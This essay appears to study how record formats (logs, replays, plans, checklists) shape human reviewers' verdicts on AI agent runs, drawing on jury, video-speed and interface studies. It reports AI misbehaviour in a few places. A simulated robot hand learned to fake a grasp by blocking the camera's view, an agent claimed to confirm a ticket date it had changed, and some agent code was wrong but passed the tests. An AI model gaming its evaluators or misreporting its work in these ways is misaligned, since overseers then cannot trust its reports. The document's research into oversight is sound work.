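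Which side comes last can also affect judgments of guilt. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, varied the order of the prosecution and the defence. In their first study, 159 people judged a case with four pieces of evidence on each side. Those who gave a judgment after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each side's complete set showed no significant difference. Pennington and Hastie's jurors always heard the defence last, so this effect can't explain their results. The effect may matter for a reviewer who forms an opinion while reading a run, because the agent's self-report usually comes at the end.

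### The razor in the back pocket

Johnson testified that Caldwell drew the razor outside the bar. Some witnesses said they saw no razor, and the pathologist later found it in Caldwell's left rear pocket. This counts against Johnson's story, because a man who dies while attacking someone with a razor is unlikely to have put it away first. A juror who favours self-defence could deal with this evidence in several ways.

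The juror could say that the razor proves Caldwell was armed, just as Johnson claimed. This is true, but it ignores where the razor was, which contradicts the story. She mentions the finding but still neglects it, because she uses only the part that seems to support the story.

She could instead suppose that Caldwell drew the razor and put it back before he fell. This explains the whole finding, but it adds an event that no witness described, and the event isn't likely just because it was possible. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the razor would end up in the pocket if Caldwell had drawn it, and a 95% chance if he hadn't. The finding is then 9.5 times as likely if he never drew it. A juror who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that he drew it at about 10%. If she stays at 50% because she has found an explanation, she has neglected the strength of the evidence.

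A better reinterpretation is that Caldwell never drew the razor, but Johnson thought he was about to. Johnson had seen it that afternoon, and he had just been punched and was up against a wall. This explains why the razor was in Caldwell's pocket and why witnesses didn't see it. It also means that Johnson's testimony was wrong on a central point, so the juror should trust the rest of it less. She must also ask whether a mistaken fear meets the judge's conditions for self-defence. A legitimate reinterpretation accepts the whole fact and its implications, even when they weaken the story.

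Hastie and Pennington warn judges that a consistent and plausible story can lead jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference. They recommend that judges explicitly guide jurors on both.

The same test applies to the museum tickets. An agent might write, "Saturday was sold out, so I booked Sunday." A reviewer can check that claim against the replay and still object that the user hadn't agreed to Sunday. If the agent writes only that it found tickets on the museum's own site, that may be true, but it doesn't explain the wrong date.

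A poor story can also harm the side that offers it. Hastie describes a 2002 study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak prosecution case won more guilty verdicts when the defence gave a weak story than when it gave none. An unconvincing excuse from an agent might likewise make a reviewer more suspicious than no excuse would.

### Credentials, brain science and brain pictures

Explanations can also persuade for reasons that have little to do with their content. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), mock jurors watched a civil trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a man's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of his credentials. As predicted, strong credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was highly complex. When jurors could follow the testimony, they relied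 mainly on its content.

The study had only 54 participants across four conditions, so it is weak evidence by itself. A 2000 follow-up by Cooper and Neuhaus found a similar pattern with the expert's pay, according to The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial lawyers and consultants. Some jurors heard the expert say in plain language that PCBs had caused liver disease and cancer in rats and mice. Others heard a complex version with terms such as "tumor induction" and "hepatomegaly". Pay made no difference to jurors who heard the plain version, but those who heard the complex version found the low-paid expert more persuasive than the highly paid one.

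The two studies support each other, though they share a lead author and a subject. Neither shows that relying on such cues made verdicts worse, because neither compared sound and unsound testimony. Someone who can't follow an argument may be right to ask who is making it and who is paying. But technical language in a model's explanation could distract a reviewer from the claim and shift her attention to the model's reputation.

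Weisberg and colleagues (2008) did vary the quality of the content. People with no training in neuroscience read short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, and bad ones were circular. Half of each kind also included irrelevant information about the brain. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, this information made bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course showed the effect too. In signal-detection terms, the irrelevant information reduced sensitivity, because it raised the ratings of bad explanations towards those of good ones.

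A later study by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins again found that adding neuroscience helped bad explanations most, and neither length nor jargon accounted for the effect. *Idea Technology and Ideology* recounts that experts thought the added neuroscience made even the good explanations worse. Length can still persuade on its own. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, and explanations that only added an empty label for the phenomenon.

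The evidence that pictures of the brain make claims more persuasive is much weaker. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people saw more scientific merit in research when it came with a colourful brain scan than with a bar graph or plain text, a result that *Empirical neuroenchantment* calls seminal. Michael and colleagues (2013) failed to replicate it, as did several other teams listed in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*. Designers of agent interfaces therefore shouldn't assume from this research that adding a picture makes a claim more believable.

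The effect of irrelevant neuroscience in text has better support, but it is also uncertain. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) describes attempts to replicate both the text and the image effects as largely unsuccessful. In the paper's two experiments, people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and rated the identical study poorly when it didn't. A reviewer's existing opinion of an agent could similarly affect how she judges its explanations.

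### From trial evidence to agent records

None of these experiments involved AI agents, but Pennington and Hastie's results give good reason to expect that two records with the same facts can lead to different verdicts. Their experiment compared evidence ordered by event with evidence ordered by witness. A short log from one agent resembles story order in that it follows the order of events. When many sub-agents work at once and each leaves its own log, as in the machine-learning run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, the record is closer to witness order.

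Even a short chronological log differs from a narrative because it lists actions without goals. If the story model applies, a reviewer who reads only the log will supply the goals herself, as the jurors did with Johnson's knife, while one who reads a narrative will get them from the agent. The two formats could then lead to different verdicts about the same tool calls, although Pennington and Hastie did not test this.

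Reviewers will often have a fluent account from the agent and scattered evidence against it, much like the jurors who heard only one side's evidence in story order. One remedy would be to put the contrary evidence into story order as well. When Pennington and Hastie did this for the defence, convictions fell from 78% to 59%, close to the 63% they found when both sides' evidence was in witness order. But hearing two well-ordered stories also made jurors more confident whichever verdict they chose, including those who chose wrongly.

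## Slow-motion replays, camera angles and recordings of agents

Frank Johnson's jurors had to infer from testimony what he meant to do with his knife, whereas the jurors at John Lewis's trial repeatedly watched slow-motion footage of the killing. Lewis shot a police officer in a Philadelphia Dunkin' Donuts in 2007. His lawyer argued on appeal that the replays had made a reflex look like a decision (Chicago Booth Review, *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, 2016). The court rejected the argument. The prosecution said the jurors couldn't be biased because they had seen the footage at normal speed as well as in slow motion (WTTW News, *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*).

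Somebody has to choose the camera angle and playback speed of a replay, even though it may seem safer than a self-report because no witness or agent writes it.

### How slow motion affects judgments of intent

Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using real surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched an action in slow motion judged it more intentional than people who watched it at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. Telling viewers how much time had actually passed reduced the effect but did not remove it.

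The researchers also simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people. All 12 jurors were ready to convict before deliberating in 39 of the juries at normal speed and 150 in slow motion. The increase looks large partly because a jury has to be unanimous. If jurors decide independently and each has a 76% chance of favouring conviction, all 12 will favour it in about 39 of 1,000 juries. Raising each juror's chance to just over 85% increases that number to 150. For a reviewer who decides alone, the same effect would be about nine percentage points.

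In four further experiments with 2,737 people, Converse and colleagues found partial support for the prosecution's argument in the Lewis case. Showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Pennsylvania's courts rely on this safeguard. In a concurring opinion in *Commonwealth v. Cash*, another Philadelphia case, Wecht (2016) agreed that the trial judge had properly allowed slow-motion footage. The jury had also seen it at normal speed, the slow version was clearly marked, and the judge had warned jurors not to let the speed inflame them. Wecht wanted judges to decide case by case, because slowing a video can help a jury understand an event but can also distort it.

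The experiments can't show which speed leads to better judgments, because nobody knows for certain what the man in the surveillance footage intended. Slow motion might have revealed real signs of deliberation. With a single clip, as in the older jury studies that used one version of one case, researchers can measure whether people object more often, but not whether they object to the right things.

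### Football referees at two speeds

Football referees judge many incidents of varying seriousness, so researchers can ask both questions. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018), 88 elite referees from five European countries judged 60 tackles from real matches. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at a quarter of that speed, then chose no card, a yellow card or a red card. The footage was otherwise identical. Two retired international referees had already decided the correct answers, and a senior UEFA official helped where they disagreed.

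The referees agreed with this panel on 61% of the tackles at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they gave harsher sanctions in slow motion. The coefficients that Spitz and colleagues report make it possible to work out what their statistical model predicts for a typical referee and a typical tackle:

| | Normal speed | Slow motion |
|---|---|---|
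| Red card when the panel chose red | 41% | 63% |
| Red card when the panel chose yellow | 6% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| c | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Here a hit is a red card that the panel would also have given, and a false alarm is a red card for a tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow. In slow motion the referees needed less evidence to give a red card, so hits and false alarms both increased. In the model, slow motion has the same effect on every tackle, so the small rise in d′ (sensitivity) means little. Letting the effect vary with the seriousness of the tackle did not significantly improve the fit.

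Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, reached a different conclusion. They showed 80 elite English officials 60 incidents from foreign leagues and asked directly whether the contact was deliberate. The officials said yes for 54% of incidents in slow motion and 56% at normal speed. Statistically, slow motion is unlikely to increase the share of yes answers by more than about two percentage points.

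Slow motion still affected their decisions. In slow motion, the officials judged incidents that had earned a yellow card in the match as less serious, and those that had earned a red card as more serious. If the original referees were right, slow motion made the officials better at telling the two apart. However, the officials agreed with a panel of senior referees who later reviewed the clips about 55% of the time at both speeds. The case that slow motion improves judgment is therefore weak, as is the case that it creates a general bias towards seeing intent.

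Expertise might explain why these officials were less susceptible than the members of the public in the first experiments, but not why the two groups of referees differed, because both worked at the top of the profession. Differences between the tasks are a more likely reason. Spitz and colleagues showed each tackle once and asked for a sanction, whereas Mather and Breivik showed each incident twice and asked about contact and intent as well. Mather and Breivik also made every clip six seconds long, so a slow-motion clip covered only a second and a half of play, while a normal-speed clip included some of the build-up and aftermath. If the build-up made some players look more deliberate, it could have hidden an effect of slow motion.

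Slow motion is more clearly useful for establishing facts. In an earlier experiment, Spitz and colleagues found that it helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially at corner kicks, where several players may be pushing each other at once, but it did not help them choose the right card. Football's rule-makers make a similar distinction in their protocol, which recommends slow motion for details such as the point of contact and normal speed for the intensity of an offence.

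A reviewer of an agent's run could apply the same distinction. Pausing the museum replay would help her read "15 March" and notice that Saturday is greyed out. It might also make the agent's mistake look more blatant than it was, because she can spend a minute studying a page that the agent processed in a moment. She would probably watch a long run speeded up, and the slow-motion experiments don't show how that would affect her. *Time and video speed perception* cites research in which viewers had difficulty recognising that a video's speed had been altered.

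### What the camera leaves out of view

A body camera, worn on a police officer's chest, films what is in front of the officer but little of the officer's own body, while a dashboard camera films the officer from outside. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in eight experiments. In the first, 250 people watched footage of three real police incidents, two of them shootings. Those who saw body-camera footage rated the officers' actions as less intentional (5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale), blamed the officers less and recommended less punishment. The difference in judged intent appeared again when actors staged a collision between two people and both kinds of camera filmed it at the same time.

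Turner and colleagues found that viewers' ratings depended more on seeing the person's body than on putting themselves in the officer's place, another possible explanation for the body-camera results. Asking some viewers to put themselves in the officer's place hardly changed their ratings. In the sixth experiment, people watched someone tip over a cup or kick over a bin. They rated the action at 6.40 when they could see the whole person, 4.97 when the camera on the person's chest showed none of the body, and 6.46 when the chest-level view included the person's arms or feet. In a further experiment, adding a photograph and name to the footage did not raise ratings in the same way.

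The simple actions in these two experiments are more informative than the police footage because the actors did act deliberately. This means that viewers who couldn't see the body were less accurate as well as more lenient, since the camera had left out some of the evidence.

The last experiment is particularly relevant to choosing between a written record and a replay. Turner and colleagues recruited 203 people in Chicago who were eligible for jury service. All read a real police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then accelerated and crashed. Some also watched a 70-second video from one of the two cameras. The participants rated the officer's intent and decided whether he should face various charges.

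| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of intent, from 1 to 7 | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would charge with assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Would charge with battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Would charge with aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |

People who only read the report thought the officer's actions were the least intentional, yet they were the most willing to charge him. Turner and colleagues had not predicted this and suggest that readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed. Ratings of intent only weakly predicted the decisions to charge. Asking reviewers only how deliberate or trustworthy an agent's run seemed might therefore reveal little about whether they would accept it.

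Other studies of camera angles have had mixed results. In *What do you see?* (Korva, Bennell and colleagues, 2022), 330 Canadian students watched a staged arrest in which a suspect fell and hit his head. They saw it from a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three. The angle had no direct effect on their judgments of the officer. Their existing attitudes to the police influenced how they interpreted some of the angles, but not the body-camera view.

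Training doesn't necessarily protect people from the effects of camera angle. Korva and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Boivin and others found that the angle affected police candidates but not university students. In earlier work by Lassiter and others, a camera that showed only the suspect made confessions seem more voluntary, even to experienced judges. A second camera may help more than a warning. Jones and others found in 2019 that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. In the same study, people who saw both body-camera and surveillance footage judged the officer much as those who saw only the surveillance footage did.

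A screen recording of an agent resembles the chest-level view without arms or feet. The reviewer sees pages change and perhaps a cursor move, but nothing else that stands for the agent. If seeing the actor matters here too, she may attribute the switch from Saturday to Sunday to the website and overlook that the agent accepted it. An action log, which lists each click as the agent's own, might counteract that impression. These experiments involved people harming or bumping into one another, so both suggestions about agents are guesses.

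### Descriptions that change what people see

Reviewers usually read something about a recording before they watch it. *Effects of Verbal Framing of Video and Attitudes Toward Police* (Park, Feigenson and Cheng, 2024) tested what happens when lawyers describe a video before jurors see it. The materials were based on the trial of Ray Tensing, an Ohio police officer who shot an unarmed driver, Samuel DuBose, during a traffic stop. Students read opening statements from both sides and then watched 40 seconds of footage from Tensing's body camera. In some versions, a lawyer told them what they would see in the video, while in others he argued the same case without describing the footage.

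When the prosecutor described the video, the students judged Tensing more responsible for the death. The defence lawyer's description had no comparable effect, perhaps because the students read the prosecutor's statement first. Neither description affected the verdicts, but 89.5% of the students who read no partisan statements found Tensing guilty of murder, which left little room for an increase. Park also worked on a conference poster from earlier the same year, *Effects of Verbal Framing on Mock Jurors' Legal Decision Making* (Lau, Saleem and colleagues, 2024). That study did find more guilty verdicts among 207 people when the prosecution described the video evidence.

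The lawyers' descriptions also changed what the students thought they had seen on six of the eight factual points that Park and colleagues measured, including clear facts as well as ambiguous ones. The video clearly shows that DuBose had put the key in the ignition before Tensing drew his gun. But students who had read the prosecutor's description were more likely to agree that Tensing was pointing the gun at DuBose's head before DuBose reached to put the key in. The defence lawyer's description made students more likely to agree that Tensing drew the gun only as he was falling, which is also plainly false.

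A description from the person under review can have a similar effect. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) gave people an officer's report with false details, such as a knife that the civilian did not have. People who also watched the body-camera footage still reached conclusions that fitted the report, although it influenced them less than it did those who only read it. A reviewer who reads an agent's self-report and then checks it against a replay is in much the same position as the people who saw both.

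People trust footage much more than a written report when they are told that the two disagree. In *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025), 1,372 people read the report of an officer who shot a man in the leg because he believed the man had a knife. The researchers told some of them that the footage showed a knife and others that it did not, but showed the footage to nobody. When the two accounts agreed, people trusted the footage more than the report by only 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. When they disagreed, the gap was 2.17 points, and people were more willing to charge the officer. In a second experiment, 208 people watched ambiguous footage, and learning of an inconsistency again reduced their trust in the report.

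Together, these studies suggest that people believe a recording over a description once they know the two conflict, but are poor at finding the conflict themselves after reading a confident description. Software that compared an agent's self-report with its log and marked the disagreements could help. Giving the reviewer both records and assuming she will notice the disagreements would be less useful.

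A video can also mislead people without any description. In *Carry-over effects of priming viewers with pro and anti-establishment messages*, Lev-On and Steinfeld (2024) used footage of Roman Zadorov, a flooring installer in Israel who had confessed to murdering a schoolgirl, re-enacting the murder for the police. He soon withdrew the confession. A week before watching the footage and again afterwards, 239 people rated how far they agreed that he was the murderer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement rose from 3.55 to 4.61 among people who heard the prosecution side's narration, and from 3.19 to 3.70 among those who heard no narration. It fell slightly, from 3.38 to 3.09, among those who heard the defence's narration, but this drop could be due to chance.

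A court acquitted Zadorov at a retrial in 2023. The silent footage had still moved viewers towards guilt, perhaps because watching a man act out a crime makes it easier to believe he committed it. In this case, a sceptical commentary may have helped viewers by reminding them that a re-enactment is not a recording of the event. Some recordings need an explanation, so removing every explanation from replays of agents would not always help reviewers.

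### The robot hand and the chosen clips

An early example shows how a recording can completely hide a failure. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. A person watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the agent received a higher reward for behavior that the model predicted people would prefer.

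OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The human evaluators had a d′ of zero for this fault because a real grasp and a false one looked alike from that angle. A second camera or a log of the object's position would have helped. The officers in the police experiments didn't choose their movements to suit the camera, but training had rewarded the robot for whatever evaluators approved of, so it could produce a false grasp without intending to deceive anybody. If people repeatedly judge agents from the same kind of recording, and those judgments feed back into training, agents may learn faults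 that the recording conceals.

The length of most recordings creates a different difficulty, since somebody has to decide which parts people should watch. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir addressed this in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), one of the first attempts to summarise an agent's behavior with automatically selected clips. Their program looked for moments when the choice of action mattered most. It gave each situation s an importance score:

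I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will eventually collect if it takes action a in situation s. The maximum and minimum are over all available actions. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, the importance score is high beside a ghost, where a wrong turn could end the game, and low in an empty corridor. A second version of the program also avoided choosing similar clips. When people judged which of two agents played better, those who watched clips from the second version were more accurate than those who watched clips chosen without regard to importance.

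This is good evidence that the choice of clips affects how well people judge an agent. However, it comes from a game with a clear score, and the method depends on the agent's own estimates. If an agent wrongly estimates that nothing is at stake in a situation, the program will leave that situation out. If the ticket agent had assigned no value to getting the right day, the switch from Saturday to Sunday would not have counted as a highlight. Web agents built on language models don't usually produce these estimates, so a designer would need another way to choose the clips.

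### Watching a web agent beside its plan

For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate users, such as a box that is already ticked to share personal data. The 22 participants, who did not know what the study was about, completed eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, with the agent's plan in a text panel beside the video. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

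Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided 85% of the manipulations when they were watching the agent and 72% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues write that avoidance improved on 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so the results for individual designs are rough.

Much of the higher average is due to the agent itself. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People watching it avoided the manipulation an average of 98% of the time on those 11 designs, but only 54% of the time on the other five. Without the agent, the rate on those five was 33%. But on one of them, a page that misleadingly suggested that users had to register, the rate was lower with the agent (25%) than without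 it (40%).

Participants avoided more manipulations when they watched an agent do a task than when they did it themselves, but they noticed fewer. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they watched, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. One said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the plan and the video, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Some participants relied on the plan alone. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

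Divided attention probably caused participants to miss some manipulations, but the study can't show how many. Everyone who watched the agent saw both the plan and the video, so there is no comparison group that saw only one. The participants also described their attention in interviews afterwards, and the researchers did not track their eyes. Watching somebody else shop may narrow a person's attention even without a second panel.

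Part of the improvement may have come from caution. In signal-detection terms, participants may have lowered their threshold for objecting without getting better at recognising a bad page. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this protected them from manipulations they had not identified. Every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure false alarms, and a participant who stopped every task would have had a perfect score.

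A replay can also show details that a plan leaves out. In the terms and conditions example, a plan that lists "accept the terms" doesn't show whether the agent looked at them first, but a viewer of the replay can see that the page never scrolled. The agent may still have read the text directly from the page's code. A log of what the agent retrieved would show whether it did.

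## Step lists, flowcharts and checklists for a web agent's finished run

The people who watched Operator could stop it mid-task, but many reviewers return to a finished run and have to decide whether to accept the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked for a better way to present finished runs. They did three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

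### Three tasks on the standard display

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once, much as people leave an agent working while they do something else. Participants used Magentic-UI's standard display of steps, summaries and screenshots, with a live view of the browser, and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

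| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

Another 11 attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems. The "acceptable" recipe lists were reasonable but differed from the expected answer, or had an error that the participant noticed but didn't mind.

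Sixteen of the 31 finished attempts were wrong. That share depends partly on how often the agent made errors and whether people could fix them, so it isn't the rate at which people miss errors. The aquarium task separates these factors a little better. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised the question and one because she happened to be watching at the right moment.

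In the only wrong pizza order, mentioned earlier, the participant believed the log's count of three items although the browser showed two. One order can't show that people generally trust text over pictures, and several participants said they preferred the visual parts of the display.

Others noticed weak points but, like the viewers in the robbery experiment, did not let them affect their decisions. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Everyone used the same display, however, so we can't tell from this study whether another format would have led to fewer errors.

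### Flowcharts, cited text and checklists

The researchers next tried three shorter formats. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they had given the agent a question and were returning to its finished answer.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited text explained the answer in a short paragraph with underlined phrases. The checklist contained requirements, which a correct answer must meet, and assumptions, which are choices the agent made that affected the answer. If the task was to find the price of a Friday train, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Friday trains. In a task about a family's museum membership, the agent might assume that the family wanted no guest passes.

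In every format, a click brought up screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full original record stayed available. The researchers made the summaries by hand to test the designs before building software to produce them. When asked if the agent's answer was correct, participants answered "yes", "no" or "insufficient information".

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
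| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per judgment | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |
| Times people turned to the full record | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The checklist did best, but each format had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The checklist's lead over the flowchart may therefore partly reflect which wrong answers were easier to spot. With the flowchart, people had to reject an incomplete list of Yellowstone hikes and a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. With the checklist, they had to reject a list of gyms near a West Virginia museum and a claim that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, had classes before seven in the morning. A reviewer might well doubt the claim about Manhattan gyms even without a checklist.

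The researchers also scored the formats differently. They counted "insufficient information" as correct for both wrong answers in the cited-text format, but for only one of the two in each of the other formats. A reviewer who chose it for the dog genome was counted as missing the error, even though she had not accepted the answer.

The evidence would be weak even if the questions had been equally hard. The difference between 9 and 15 of 23 is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points if the judgments are independent. Rotating the same questions through all three formats would have removed the worst of these problems.

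The checklist told people what had to be true without giving them a connected account of how the agent had found out. Several disliked this, and one said the context was "very torn apart". But the time people spent and their visits to the full record suggest that the checklist may have helped because people who were uncomfortable with it went back to check the original evidence. If so, a checklist that people found easier to use might work less well.

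People's preferences were also a poor guide to how useful a display was for checking. On average, participants liked the standard display least of the four, but the eight whom the researchers asked about checking ranked it most useful because of its detail. They ranked the checklist second and the flowchart last.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the replies. People trusted replies more when they came with citations, even when the citations were picked at random from other people's questions. They checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any. The experiment did not measure whether people caught errors, but it suggests that links to evidence can reassure people who never open them.

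### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

Six of the 12 participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another reasoned that the steps seemed logical, so the answer was probably correct.

These participants were comparing the agent's plan with the one they would have made, which does catch some errors. The Yellowstone task was to find highly rated hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant rejected the agent's answer because the summary showed no step in which the agent read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child.

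But suppose the agent had included that step and done it badly, for instance by reading only the first two reviews of each hike. A flowchart with a box labelled "check reviews for families" would look the same. A sensible plan is strong evidence of a sound run only if agents with bad runs tend to have bad plans. When an agent plans well and then makes a mistake on one page, a reviewer can tell almost nothing from the plan about whether the answer is right. The plan can still be complete and plausible, qualities that also make jurors confident in a story.

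Four participants gave a related reason, that the display contained evidence. One accepted a wrong answer because it showed support "for all the criteria that I can think of". Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots behind a claim. The highlights made it easy to confirm what the agent had found but couldn't show pages it never visited. One participant preferred the checklist because it alone showed what the agent had failed to find.

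Hiding the process would not solve this, because people also used it to find errors, and some struggled to see how the parts of the run fitted together when they used the cited text and the checklist. These reasons come from what 12 people said and wrote as they worked. The participants described making this mistake, which is good evidence that reviewers make it, but much weaker evidence of how often they make it or how much a flowchart encourages it.

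### A combined interface and more confidence in wrong answers

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record. Reviewers could click a requirement to see the relevant line of text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. The interface also had a short summary with citations, highlights and links to the original websites.

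Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the combined interface and four with a copy of the standard display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the questions across the two displays, so this comparison avoids the earlier study's main fault. Participants were right 73% of the time with the standard display and 77% with the combined interface.

The published averages make it possible to work out the number of judgments behind those percentages:

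| | Standard display | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected on the standard display. With the usual correction for small counts, d′ (sensitivity) rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but this increase also depends on those two judgments and is about as large as its standard error.

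Confidence rose most when people had accepted a wrong answer. The average rose by 0.85 standard deviations after a correction for small samples (Hedges' g). The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 11 wrong acceptances on each display were independent, although they came from only 12 people and four wrong answers.

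On the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than those who accepted a right one. On the combined interface, the two groups were about equally confident. If this pattern is real, the combined interface would do more harm than the unchanged accuracy suggests, because a company could no longer use low confidence to decide which verdicts to send to a second reviewer.

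The gain in speed is less certain than the rise in confidence. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the combined interface, but the interval for that effect includes zero. People caught the same number of errors with each display, but the interface may still have affected accuracy. With 24 judgments per display, the true change could be anywhere from a decline of nearly 30 percentage points to an improvement of the same size. A study would need about 160 judgments of wrong answers per display to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 69%, and more if each person's answers tend to be alike.

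Participants could also search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, since those people relied less on either one. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so accuracy with both displays may be lower in practice than in the study.

### How a claim becomes a tick

The checklist's green ticks are a likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers ticked each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when they knew the record was false.

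The agent that bought Sunday museum tickets claimed to have confirmed the date. Under the researchers' rule, that claim would put a green tick beside "tickets are for Saturday 14 March". The reviewer would then see the claim twice, in the agent's words and as a symbol that people associate with inspection. Highlighting the agent's sentence would seem to add a third piece of support. All three would come from the agent's claim, and nobody would have compared the date with the order.

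A tick copied from the agent's own claim could mislead a reviewer who takes it for the result of a separate check. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to have met the requirement or not, and that it claims success in 95% of the cases where it succeeded and 80% of those where it failed. The tick should then raise her estimate of success from 50% to 54%. If she thinks it comes from a separate check that wrongly passes only 10% of failures, she will raise her estimate to about 90%.

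Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that false ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, but they did not test the ticks separately. The links, highlights and summary could have had the same effect. One participant distrusted the ticks, saying that the system seemed completely confident in every one. A simple test would compare ticks copied from the agent's text with ticks that software derives from outside evidence, such as the museum's confirmation email, and label the source of each.

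Ticks from a real test can also reassure people too much. The 36 people mentioned earlier, who missed silent defects while feeling confident, took part in an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). They used a coding agent to write short Python programs that had to pass a set of automatic checks. In some tasks the agent's code was wrong but passed anyway. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

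They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it, at 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones, though finding and repairing a fault takes longer than overlooking one.

These checks were independent of the agent, unlike the ticks in the web study. They were misleading because they tested less than the task required. The experiment had no version without checks, so it can't show that the passed checks made reviewers confident. But reviewers did confidently miss errors, in a larger sample than the web study had and on work with objectively correct answers.

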